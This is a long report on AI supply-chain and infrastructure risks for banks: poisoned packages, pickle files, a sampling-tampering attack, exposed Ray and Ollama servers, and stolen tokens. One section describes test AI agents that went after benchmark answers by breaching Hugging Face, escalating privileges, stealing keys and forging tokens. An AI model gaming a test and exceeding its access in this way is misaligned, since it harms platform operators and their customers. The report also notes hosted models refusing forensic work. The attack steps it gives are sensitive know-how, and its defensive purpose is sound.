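| Signed releases | Exposes the false packages, if users insist on a signature | Fails, because the pipeline signed the malicious files |
| Waiting a day before installing | Avoids both false releases | Avoids the false release |

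A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A bank that records the hash of each approved package can have its installer reject anything else. Checking the version number alone isn't enough, because attackers can redirect a version label to different code, as they did with Trivy. The bank also has to lock the versions of indirect components, such as LiteLLM in the earlier example, which the developer never asked for. LiteLLM's official container image escaped the March attack because its makers had locked the versions of everything inside it.

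A signature confirms which pipeline produced a file, but the pipeline may have started from the wrong code. In October, the build record for the container image listed the lookalike project as its source. The genuine source code on GitHub contained no malware, so comparing the package with it would have revealed the added files. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing product, recommends this comparison. It also recommends a private store that supplies only packages the firm has checked, which would give a bank one place to enforce its rules.

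A bank can reduce the danger further by using fewer packages. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of a Python package from Mistral, a French model developer. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through the package, according to LiteLLM (2026).

A gateway also needs to contact only a short list of addresses, mainly those of its model providers. If the bank's network blocks all other addresses, malware that reaches the gateway can't easily send out what it has collected. This would have worked against both attacks even if no one had recognised the malware.

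### Waiting against patching

Delaying updates protects a bank from false releases but leaves known flaws open for longer, and attackers may need only hours to exploit a new flaw. LiteLLM's users faced both dangers within weeks. In March, the project told them to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 turned out to contain a serious flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in the code that checks gateway keys. A bank that stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the false releases but still had this flaw.

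Waiting to install a new package helps only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that in October several security companies spotted malware within six minutes of its publication. These companies scan new packages automatically, so waiting doesn't depend on less careful firms installing them first. But the March malware was found partly by luck, because it crashed machines. Trend Micro thinks it could otherwise have run for days or weeks, in which case a one-day wait would not have helped.

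Software released after an attack can also contain malware. In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into two versions of Ultralytics, an image-recognition package. The company issued a clean version, but users soon reported malware in two later ones, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*.

The conflict is limited because most updates don't fix an urgent flaw. A bank could wait a week before installing new features and ordinary bug fixes, with almost no downside. It could install an update sooner if the update fixes a flaw that an attacker can reach, after comparing the package with its source. If only a few internal applications can connect to the gateway, the fix for even a serious flaw may be able to wait a day. If the gateway is open to the internet, the bank can close that access while it checks the fix.

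LiteLLM plans to ease the conflict by giving organisations fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit the flaw. This would help the firms that receive the fixes early, but any attacker who obtained one could study it while users without the fix remained unprotected.

### Model files that run code

A bank that checks every software package can still run malicious code by opening a model file. Many Python tools have traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can therefore add an instruction that starts a program when the file loads. The model may still work normally, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the attack.

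Safer formats contain only data. A safetensors file, for example, has a short header listing the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to run. Newer versions of PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, also restrict what a pickle file can do unless the user turns the protection off. With any format, the loading program itself can still have flaws.

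A safe format doesn't help if the download also includes Python files that the model needs to run. Some models need such files, and a bank should review them as it would any other program. Datasets can also trigger malicious code, and one played a part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A sensible rule for the example bank would be to load unfamiliar models only in a container with no credentials or network connection, convert them to a data-only format, and record the hash of the result.

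A recorded hash also protects the fraud model once it is in use, because the server can refuse to load a file whose hash doesn't match. But if someone altered the model before the hash was recorded, this check would detect only later changes.

### Inference software that changes the answer

An attacker can also leave the model file intact and alter the inference server. Yao and colleagues tested such an attack in their 2026 paper on financial advice. It targets the sampling step, in which the server picks each next token at random according to the model's probabilities. The altered server sometimes multiplies the probability of the attacker's chosen words by a fixed factor, but only where those words were already plausible.

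Suppose the model is completing a sentence about a borrower's outlook and gives "negative" a probability of 50%, "stable" 30% and "uncertain" 20%. The altered server doubles the weight of "stable" and rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%, which raises "stable" to about 46%. If the server does this in three of every ten cases, the probability of "stable" averages about 35%, and every answer is still one the model could have given.

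The motive could be strong. Yao and colleagues estimate that a company with $1 billion of debt and a BBB rating would save $2.5 million to $7.5 million a year in interest if its rating rose by one notch.

In experiments on credit assessments and investment recommendations, the attack made the favoured words 1.8 to 1.9 times as common. Six detectors examined the output, and none flagged it. The attack also preserved watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify text as machine-written. It worked with three watermarking methods and three families of model.

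These results only measure changes in wording. In one example, the favoured words rose from 1.2% to 2.2% of the text, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how such a change would affect an actual rating. An analyst who checks the borrower's accounts might not be swayed by a few more favourable words.

Their claim that the attack is hard to detect is also weaker than it sounds. They use a standard measure of how far the altered probabilities differ from the original ones, and treat any value below 0.5 as hard to detect. By their formula, a difference of 0.5 guarantees only that an auditor who accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm needs at least ten tokens to detect the attack. Their worked example also miscalculates the upper limit on the difference as 0.41. The correct figure is 0.68, which is above their threshold. The actual difference could still be much smaller than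 this limit, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

An auditor with a clean copy of the model could do better than the six detectors. Suppose the bank runs the same questions on a clean server and finds that favourable words normally make up 1.2% of the text. If the suspect server produces 2.2%, a sample of about 900 words would reveal the difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This assumes each word is independent, but real words cluster, so the bank might need several thousand, which is still practical. The test would work less well if the attacker favoured only one borrower, or if a cloud company ran the model and the bank couldn't obtain a copy.

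Yao and colleagues report that generating better random numbers in software did not stop the attack, but that combining a quantum random-number generator with hardware isolation blocked it completely. They credit the quantum generator with making the attacker's prepared targets useless, and they want regulators to require certified quantum generators for high-risk financial AI. But in the basic attack they describe, the server changes the probabilities before it makes the random choice, and a better source of randomness can't undo that. The isolation probably matters more, since it can stop an intruder from altering the server's code.

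A bank that runs its own inference server can start more cheaply by checking the hashes of the installed packages. Confidential computing can add signed proof that the server is running the approved software. The same measures would protect the fraud model. Without them, tampered server software could lower one merchant's fraud scores while the model file still passed its check.

Yao and colleagues demonstrated the attack only in experiments and describe no case of criminals using it. The LiteLLM malware stole credentials and wasn't designed to change answers. But its backdoor could have installed other programs, so an attacker who used it to enter a gateway could then have altered the answers passing through.

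## What happens when the AI platform itself is breached?

Even a bank that checks every package and model file it downloads still depends on the company that stores them. Hugging Face runs a platform where firms and researchers store and share public and private models and datasets. In July 2026 an intruder spent about two and a half days inside it. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a technical timeline, which included its own mistakes, on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, and Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) describes the attack step by step. Delinea sells software for managing credentials, so it has a reason to emphasize the role of credentials in the attack.

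OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the intruder was a group of AI agents it was testing, and that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the agents entered the platform's own systems on 11 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the actions failed. Delinea counts only 271 actions in the phases that reached the company's internal systems, so the total is a better measure of how much the agents tried than of the damage they did.

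### A dataset that made a worker read its own files

When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face prepares it so that visitors can see the first rows and search the rest. A program called a worker opens the uploaded files and uses a configuration file in the dataset to find each part of the data. The worker therefore follows instructions written by a stranger while running inside the platform's own network.

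The agents first tried to make the worker fetch data from an internal web address that provides cloud credentials, but a list of permitted addresses blocked the request. They then used HDF5, a file format for large tables that lets one file point to another that holds its data. The agents pointed to files on the worker itself, and the worker returned their contents as if they were rows of the dataset.

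The agents had not yet run any of their own code, but they now had the worker's source code and its settings, which contained cloud keys and a database password that never expired. The list of permitted addresses covered only requests to other machines, and nothing restricted which local files a dataset could reference.

The source code showed that the worker passed some configuration files through a template engine, a program that fills placeholders in text and can also carry out instructions. The agents put a template expression into a field meant for a number, and the engine ran it because nothing limited what templates could do. According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

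The example bank needs a similar worker to open each borrower's documents and cut them into passages for the loan assistant. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends watching for workers that start a command shell or a downloader. That might have exposed the template attack but not the file reading, which started no new program. It would be safer for the bank to confine the worker the way it would confine an unfamiliar model, with no credentials or network connection, and to have a separate program put the finished passages into the document store.

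### From one worker to several clusters

Kubernetes gives each container a token for contacting the software that controls the cluster. The agents read the worker's token at 10:10 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They also returned to the internal address that issues cloud credentials. Code in the container could contact this address directly, without being checked against the list of permitted addresses, and the address supplied the more powerful credentials of the underlying machine. Hugging Face could have prevented this with a setting that blocks containers from reaching it.

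A machine in a cluster is allowed to request tokens for the containers it runs. Calif, a security company, showed in earlier research that an intruder who can pose as the machine can therefore pose as any of those containers. It noted that most operators don't care which container runs on which machine, so sensitive and untrusted containers can end up on the same machine.

The agents requested tokens for a storage driver, a program that attaches disks to containers. Hugging Face had allowed this driver to create containers anywhere in the cluster, and no rule blocked containers configured with full access to their host machine. At 19:53 the agents started a container with its host's entire file system attached, which gave them control of the host.

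Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agents read the cluster's stored secrets, including one record that gave any program with permission to read it all 136 of the keys it held. The agents used one key to add their own devices to Hugging Face's private network. Another key belonged to an internal service that managed access to the company's clusters, and Hugging Face had given this service the same administrator credential on many of them. At 22:43, the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second.

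It is less clear how far the agents moved laterally from there. Delinea says they reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared credential. OpenAI confirms that they obtained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and, in another, a container with full access to its host.

The agents took about twelve and a half hours to spread from the worker to other clusters, which isn't especially fast. They needed almost ten hours to get control of the worker's machine, while the criminals in CrowdStrike's figures began to spread after 29 minutes on average. The agents' advantage was being able to try thousands of approaches with little effort. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes the timeline's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

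### An alarm at the weekend

Several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems detected signs of the intrusion. AI software that sorts alerts combined these signs and identified an attack, but the alert's priority stayed too low for the staff on duty to be called. According to Delinea, the company admits that it lost "precious time" as a result. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says instead that the systems never connected the signs. Delinea's version is better supported because it quotes the timeline directly and agrees with the disclosure of 16 July.

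It is unclear how long the mistake delayed the response. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, which suggests staff began to respond on Monday 13 July. Almost 40 hours passed between the agents' first administrator access to other clusters, late on Saturday, and their last recovered action. If someone had answered an alarm on Saturday afternoon, they could probably have shut down the worker before the agents took control of its machine.

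SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, says the early probing produced weak signals, none serious enough on its own to pass to a human. It recommends planting fake credentials, because an agent can't easily tell them from real ones. No legitimate program has a reason to use a fake key, so even one attempt is a strong sign of an intruder. A fake among the 136 keys might have raised a clear alarm on Saturday evening.

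### What the agents reached

According to the timeline's summary, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names suggest a link to cybersecurity tests. The agents also read records of customers' searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, public datasets or the software packages it publishes.

The finding about packages matters to firms that only download from the platform, because the agents had gained permission to change the company's source code. OpenAI says they downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they proposed a change to a private repository and triggered its automatic build. The change never reached a release, and noze reports that the published packages and container images match their expected hashes. If it had been released, customers could have installed malicious code from a source they trusted, as LiteLLM's users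 did.

Some defenses worked. The platform's main database accepted connections only from approved addresses, so the agents never got in. Access rules also blocked 84 operations on stored credentials and cluster keys. As Delinea points out, these defenses didn't depend on anyone noticing the attack.

The agents' goal also limited the damage. They were looking for test answers, and they sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates it. A criminal with the same access might have looked for models to hold for ransom. Fortune (2026) reports that in July the security company Sysdig found ransomware that targets trained models on company networks. The small loss at Hugging Face is therefore a poor guide to what another intruder would take.

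One of the stolen secrets was the key that the platform uses to sign certain identity tokens. Anyone with this key can forge tokens that the platform will accept. According to Delinea, investigators saw the agents use forged tokens only on the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to a cybersecurity test, so it may be part of the five datasets. The user probably couldn't have prevented the download by cancelling their own tokens, because the agents didn't need those tokens.

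Both companies have an interest in giving a reassuring account. But OpenAI had records from the other end of the attack, and its report matches Hugging Face's on most of the main points, which makes a large undiscovered theft less likely.

### What the repairs fix

Hugging Face closed both ways into the worker and rebuilt the machines that the agents had controlled. As a precaution, it also wiped and rebuilt a core cluster. It replaced every credential its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and Delinea considers this the largest burden of the incident. With long-lived keys shared by many systems, proving which ones were safe would have been very hard.

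| Repair | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the file-reading and template flaws | The agents' two ways into the worker | Other flaws in programs that open strangers' files |
| Keeping containers away from the address that supplies machine credentials | Posing as the machine | Theft of credentials kept in a container's settings |
| Stricter rules on new containers | Starting a container with full access to its host | Flaws in the kernel that containers share |
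| Replacing all credentials | Further use of anything the agents stole | A new theft, if many keys again sit in one record |
| Shutting down and rebuilding the service with the shared credential | Administrator access to many clusters with one key | Mistakes in the permissions of its replacement |
| Alerts that call someone within minutes, on any day | Another weekend without a response | Attacks that the system rates as minor |

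### Hosted models that refused the evidence

To reconstruct the attack, the investigators had to give a model large amounts of attack code. They first tried commercial models that run on their providers' machines. Forlini identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

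The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight (downloadable) model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so the attack data, including the stolen credentials, did not have to leave the company.

The model was especially useful because the agents had disguised their traffic by splitting it into pieces, compressing it and scrambling it with a key. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators recovered after decoding. A firm that cancelled only the credentials found by the simple search would have left the other three-quarters usable.

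Hugging Face says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It reported the problem to the providers and advises other firms to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. This position is reasonable, because if the filters accepted any request that claimed to be part of an investigation, attackers could make the same claim. Providers could approve known investigators in advance, but SANS argues that an exception process is no substitute for a tested model. A bank has another reason to investigate on its own machines, because its logs may contain customer data.

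The bank should also download GLM-5.2 in advance. Hugging Face hosts the model, so a bank that waited until Hugging Face was breached would have to download its investigation tool from the breached platform.

### What a bank could have done

Suppose the example bank had downloaded the loan assistant's search model from Hugging Face and kept a private dataset of past card payments there for retraining the fraud model. Its build pipeline held a token that could read and change everything in the bank's Hugging Face account.

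Before July, the bank could have kept its own copy of the search model and recorded the copy's hash. The loan assistant could then have restarted even if Hugging Face had closed for repairs. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes one product, Artifactory, that stores copies of the platform's models inside the firm. Such a product needs its own updates, though. Willison notes that the release notes for one version of Artifactory list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff.

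The payment data would have been safer on the bank's own storage. If the bank had a good reason to use the platform, it could have encrypted the data first and kept the key. Encryption would have prevented Hugging Face from offering previews or searches of the dataset, but the bank hardly needs these for retraining.

The pipeline needed only a short-lived token that could read one model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that AI attackers don't change the advice to limit tokens this way. The bank should also have searched for tokens its staff had accidentally published. On 10 July the agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform.

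On 16 July, Hugging Face advised all users to replace their tokens and review recent account activity. The bank could do both within hours if it had a list of the systems that held a token. It could also compare its model files with the hashes it had recorded before 9 July. For a file first downloaded during the intrusion, the bank would need a copy or a hash from the model's developer, because an intruder could have changed both the file and the hash shown on the platform.

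The bank could not have known about the intrusion while it was happening. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer data, and it published its finding about the five datasets on 27 July. During those eleven days, the bank would have had to decide whether to treat its payment data as stolen. OpenAI was in the same position on 17 July, when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. It connected the attack with its own agents three days later.

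The bank also could not have seen the record with 136 keys or the shared administrator credential. It could have sent the platform security questions before signing up. But Hugging Face calls the shared credential a mistake in its own set-up, and an honest answer might not have mentioned a mistake nobody had noticed.

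## How do exposed servers, connectors and stolen keys let attackers in?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to find flaws in a program that opened strangers' files, but many intruders have an easier way in. Some connect to an AI server that requires no password, and others use a token or key that a firm left in published code or shared with a supplier.

### Servers built for trusted networks

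Developers built many AI tools for small teams that share machines behind a firewall, where a login seems unnecessary. One is Ray, an open-source framework that runs users' AI programs across a cluster of machines. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, expects whoever installs it to provide the security around it. If nobody does, anyone who can reach Ray's control page can run programs on the whole cluster.

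One changed setting can put such a tool on the internet. Suppose a data scientist at the example bank is retraining the fraud model on rented machines and wants to check its progress from home. The tool accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so she sets it to accept them from any network, and the bank's cloud firewall happens to allow this. The tool's page now opens for her and for anyone else who finds the address, and no alarm goes off because nothing has broken.

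SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes the same weakness in Ollama, a popular inference server that people run on their own computers. Ollama is private by default, but changing one setting opens it to the public.

### The attacks on Ray clusters

In early November 2025, the security company Oligo found attackers taking over Ray clusters around the world. According to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), the attackers first sent Ray servers a small job that would make each one contact an address they were watching. If a server made contact, they knew it would run their commands. They then sent it jobs that measured its processors and searched for cloud credentials. When a job failed, they read the reason in Ray's log and corrected the job.

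Ray can assign a job to a particular machine. The attackers used this feature to run their malware on every machine in a cluster, so they did not need another flaw for lateral movement. The compromised clusters then searched the internet for more clusters to attack.

The attackers mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. They typically took about 60% of a cluster's capacity, disguised the miner as a system process, and hid its GPU use from Ray's display. They also shut down miners that rival gangs had installed. One victim's cluster had thousands of machines and would cost more than $3 million a year to rent, so 60% of it would be worth about $35,000 a week.

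A bank with such a cluster would probably lose more from stolen data than from stolen computing time. The attackers took database passwords from Ray's settings, including one that gave full control of a company's production database. Another victim's machine was connected to a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't show that anyone copied the drive, and they don't name any banks among the victims.

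Ray's lack of a login is listed as CVE-2023-48022 but has no fix. Anyscale disputes that it is a flaw, because Ray is safe on the closed network it was designed for. A bank can therefore install every update promptly and still have an open Ray cluster.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but don't say how many the attackers had entered. Some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The growth rate is also uncertain, because Lumelsky and Elbaz call the increase tenfold, but it would be much larger if there were only a few thousand such servers in early 2024, as they also report.

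Shutting down the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. They distributed their malware through GitLab, a site for sharing code, until GitLab removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they had moved to GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

### Counting open Ollama servers

Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 different public Ollama servers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 kept reappearing and accounted for most of the sightings, so an attacker who needs a server that stays online has far fewer than 175,000 to choose from.

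Counts made at a single point in time are lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found about 10,600 exposed Ollama servers after leaving out hosts that ran more than 45 services, which were probably honeypots. In April 2026, *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by the independent blogger insecurestack, found over 25,000 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The same search had found 1,139 in September 2025, but Shodan has since become better at recognising Ollama, so the real growth was probably smaller.

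These results suggest that between 10,000 and 30,000 genuine servers are open at any one time. The security company Cyera put the number at about 300,000 in May 2026, but its count may include servers that were online only briefly, as the SentinelLABS total does.

### A flaw that leaks the server's memory

Cyera published its estimate when it disclosed a serious flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, which it called Bleeding Llama. A GGUF model file begins with a description of the blocks of numbers that follow, including the size of each. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026), an attacker can send a file that overstates the size of a block. A vulnerable server relies on the stated size, so it reads past the end of the data into adjacent memory.

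*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that this memory can include provider keys, the application's instructions to the model and other users' conversations. An attacker needs only three requests and no login to exploit the flaw, which has a CVSS score of 9.1. If the example bank ran its loan assistant on an open Ollama server, a stranger could collect pieces of loan agreements while loan officers were asking the assistant about them.

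The developers released a fix on 25 February 2026, ten weeks before Cyera announced the flaw on 5 May. A bank that installs routine updates within a month would have had the fix before the announcement, but one that updates only after a security warning would have been vulnerable for all ten weeks. During that time, anyone who compared the old and new versions might have found the flaw.

### How a connector gets past the second factor

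A connector is a standing permission that lets one program read data held by another. Suppose the bank wants its loan assistant to look up borrowers in Salesforce, an online service that stores customer records. An administrator logs in to Salesforce with her password and a code from her phone, then approves a list of permitted actions. Salesforce gives the assistant an access token, which might last an hour, and a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens. This system is called OAuth.

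OAuth keeps the administrator's password from the assistant and lets the bank cancel the assistant's access without affecting hers. But the assistant has to work when nobody is there to type in a code, so Salesforce checks only the token. A thief who copies the tokens can often get in the same way, and changing the administrator's password may not stop them.

The danger is greater when a supplier holds tokens for many firms. Salesloft, which makes sales software, held tokens for customers of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Between March and June 2025, an intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud account and took the customers' tokens, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports. Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account, according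 to CyberScoop.

The intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of customer data from Salesforce, beginning by 8 August and continuing until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). One request was for up to 10,000 support cases. The intruder searched the stolen records for cloud keys and passwords, which people often paste into support cases when they ask for help. Google's investigators therefore think the main aim was to find more credentials.

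On 9 August, the intruder also used Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Google discovered the email thefts later, and on 28 August told Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the service as stolen. A firm that relied on the earlier advice, which covered only Salesforce, would have left its other connections open for another eight days.

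Google told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). Many others may have lost data without announcing it. Larsen and colleagues name no victims, so it is unclear how many were financial firms. Abu Dhabi's financial centre, ADGM, hosts a UAE Cyber Security Council alert about the thefts, which suggests that ADGM considered them relevant to its members.

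After the Drift thefts, a similar attack through another supplier, Gainsight, affected major Salesforce customers in November 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Cyber Briefing Issue 6* (2025).

### Tools that act for whoever asks

Many AI agents reach a firm's systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a list of actions, such as looking up a customer, and carries out the ones the agent requests. It often holds a credential for the system it connects to.

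Some MCP servers have no login because their developers expected them to run on the user's own computer. If someone at the bank opens such a server to the internet, a stranger can request the same actions the agent can. The server carries them out with the bank's credential, so the stranger doesn't need to steal it.

The Ollama scan gives a rough idea of how often people expose AI systems that could use tools, though it didn't count MCP servers. SentinelLABS reports that 48% of the hosts advertised a model that can request tools, but many of these hosts may have no tools connected. SentinelLABS considers tool access without a login the most serious risk it found.

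The example bank could protect an MCP server by requiring a login and passing on the permissions of the officer who made the request. A request made on her behalf could then open only her own loan files. The server should also offer narrow actions, because one that looks up a single borrower by name gives an intruder much less than one that runs any database query.

### Selling other people's model access

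A thief with a model key doesn't have to enter the victim's network. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company alleges that a group it calls Storm-2139 built a business on keys stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft noticed in July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to make prohibited images.

According to the complaint, the group wrote a program that let users request images through a form, without writing any code. The group's own server passed each request to Azure with a stolen key. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities, on other companies' accounts.

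The complaint says Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the group got all the keys. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a blog post from the same day, says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources. Both can be true if public code supplied only some of the keys. Attackers can also steal keys from a gateway, as they did with the LiteLLM malware.

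Microsoft sued the group on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, and the court let Microsoft seize a website the group used. Some suspected members then emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer suspects to the police.

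The outcome of the case is unclear. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, says the seizure cut off the group's income. The list mentions arrests or prison sentences in two other cases but none in this one. Law360's summary shows no judgment, so a court may never have tested Microsoft's claims.

Storm-2139 wanted images, but a thief with a bank's key could also do other harm. Azure's keys work for some requests that manage uploaded files and train models on them, so the thief might be able to reach loan documents the bank had uploaded for training. If the thief kept generating prohibited images, Microsoft could also suspend the bank's account, which would shut down its loan assistant.

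### How far the defences would have helped

A defence that would have stopped the attacks on Ray may not stop a thief with a stolen token, because the thief uses it on a supplier's system without connecting to the bank's network.

| Defence | Open Ray cluster | Stolen Drift token | Stolen model key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public address | Keeps out attackers who aren't already in the bank's network | Doesn't help, because the data is at Salesforce | Makes the key useless elsewhere, if the provider accepts requests only from the bank's network |
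| Login by default | Keeps out anyone without a credential | Doesn't help, because the token replaces the login | Doesn't help, because the key is the login |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Limit what the attackers can reach from the cluster | Limit the data exposed and how long a copied token works | Stop the thief when the token expires |
| Limits on outbound connections | Block the miner and remote control | Don't help, because the data leaves from Salesforce | Don't help, because the requests come from the thief's server |
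| Spending alerts | Help only if the attackers add machines | Don't help | Reveal heavy use within hours |

Removing the public address is the best defence for Ray and Ollama. The data scientist could still see the same page through the bank's private network. A login is also worth adding, because without one, an intruder who entered the bank's network through another machine could take over the cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz suggest putting a program in front of Ray that checks who is connecting.

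Limits on outbound connections work well against this kind of malware only if they restrict traffic to a short list of approved addresses. The miner's encrypted traffic looked like ordinary web browsing, so a rule that allows all web traffic would have let it through. The attackers also stored their malware on GitLab and GitHub, which a bank's developers may need to reach. Even with those sites allowed, blocking the mining service and the attackers' control servers would have removed most of their profit.

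A firm using Drift could have restricted the internet addresses from which the token worked. Google published 20 addresses linked to the thefts, and 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If Salesforce had accepted the token only from Drift's own servers, requests from those addresses would have failed. But the intruder had also been inside Drift's cloud account and might have sent the requests from there instead. Because of that access, short-lived tokens would have helped only if the intruder could no longer copy new ones.

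Narrower permissions would have limited the loss wherever the requests came from. A website chat agent needs to record a visitor's details and perhaps find the right salesperson. It seldom needs to read old support cases, let alone export thousands of them. But suppliers often decide which permissions their products request, so the bank might have to choose between granting them all and doing without the connector.

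Microsoft recommends replacing permanent model keys with its identity service, which issues temporary tokens and lets a firm set permissions by role. But permanent keys remain the default for most Azure services, so a firm has to choose the safer method itself.

Spending alerts limit losses from a stolen key only if someone responds. Suppose the loan assistant normally costs $200 a day, and a thief adds $4,000 a day from 12 a.m. on a Saturday. If the bank only checks its monthly bill, it could lose about $120,000. An alert set at $400 a day would go off before 2:30 a.m., but if nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief will have spent about $9,500. A cap that blocks further requests at $400 would stop this automatically. It would also shut off the loan assistant, but the bank can do without it for a weekend. A thief who spends only $150 a day would trigger neither the alert nor the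 cap.

### Are these attacks more common than attacks on isolation?

Judging by the documented cases, attackers probably get in more often through exposed servers, connectors and stolen keys than through container escapes. Criminals have run programs on open Ray clusters, copied data with Drift's tokens and, if Microsoft's complaint is right, sold access with stolen keys. Researchers carried out the container escapes on shared AI platforms described earlier. Attackers also have a reason to prefer the easier method, since with an open server or a working key they don't have to find a flaw.

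Statistics on financial firms are consistent with this but not conclusive. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI, deepfakes, and supply chain compromise are rewriting the financial sector* reports that supply-chain compromise contributed to about 30% of breaches at financial institutions in 2025. That figure covers file-transfer products and managed services as well as connectors, and it doesn't separate out AI systems. Verizon found that more breaches began with an exploited flaw than with a misused credential, but the exploited flaws would include those in servers left open to the internet.

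Help Net Security also reports that 97% of organisations with AI-related security incidents lacked adequate controls on access to their AI. This would be strong evidence that inadequate controls help cause incidents if most organisations without incidents had adequate ones, but very weak evidence if, say, 95% of them lacked them too.

Some attacks are also easier to detect than others. Anyone can count open Ollama servers from outside, and a firm that gets an unexpected bill has a reason to investigate. A container escape is easier to miss because most of the evidence is on the provider's host, which customers can't inspect. The real difference may be smaller than it appears from the published cases, and a single unnoticed escape on a large platform could expose as many organisations as the Drift thefts did.

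## Can one provider's failure hit many firms at once?

The Drift thefts reached so many organisations because they had all given tokens to the same supplier. Any one of those firms might have checked the supplier carefully and reasonably judged it safe. But a single firm's assessment doesn't show the risk that hundreds of firms will lose data together, because that risk depends on which suppliers the other firms have chosen.

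### Twenty banks and one provider

Suppose twenty banks each run their own AI systems, and each bank's systems have a 2% chance a year of a serious failure, such as a long outage or a large data theft. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so a failure at one bank doesn't make a failure at another more likely. On average, 0.4 banks would have a serious failure each year. At least one bank would have one in about a third of years, but the chance of ten or more banks having one in the same year is below two in a trillion.

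All twenty banks then move to one provider, which has a 1% chance of failing each year. This halves each bank's risk and lowers the expected number of bank failures to 0.2 a year. But all twenty banks now fail together, on average once every hundred years.

Whether the move was a good idea depends on how much harm failures do when they happen together. If each bank's failure does the same harm regardless of whether others fail, the shared provider halves the damage. But banks can partly substitute for one another. A customer whose card stops working can pay with another bank's card, unless that bank has failed too.

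Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that two failures do four times the harm of one and twenty do 400 times as much. The average yearly harm is then 0.55 units with separate systems and 4 units with the shared provider, about seven times as much. No bank would see this increase in its own figures, because its own risk fell from 2% to 1%.

### How concentrated is the dependence?

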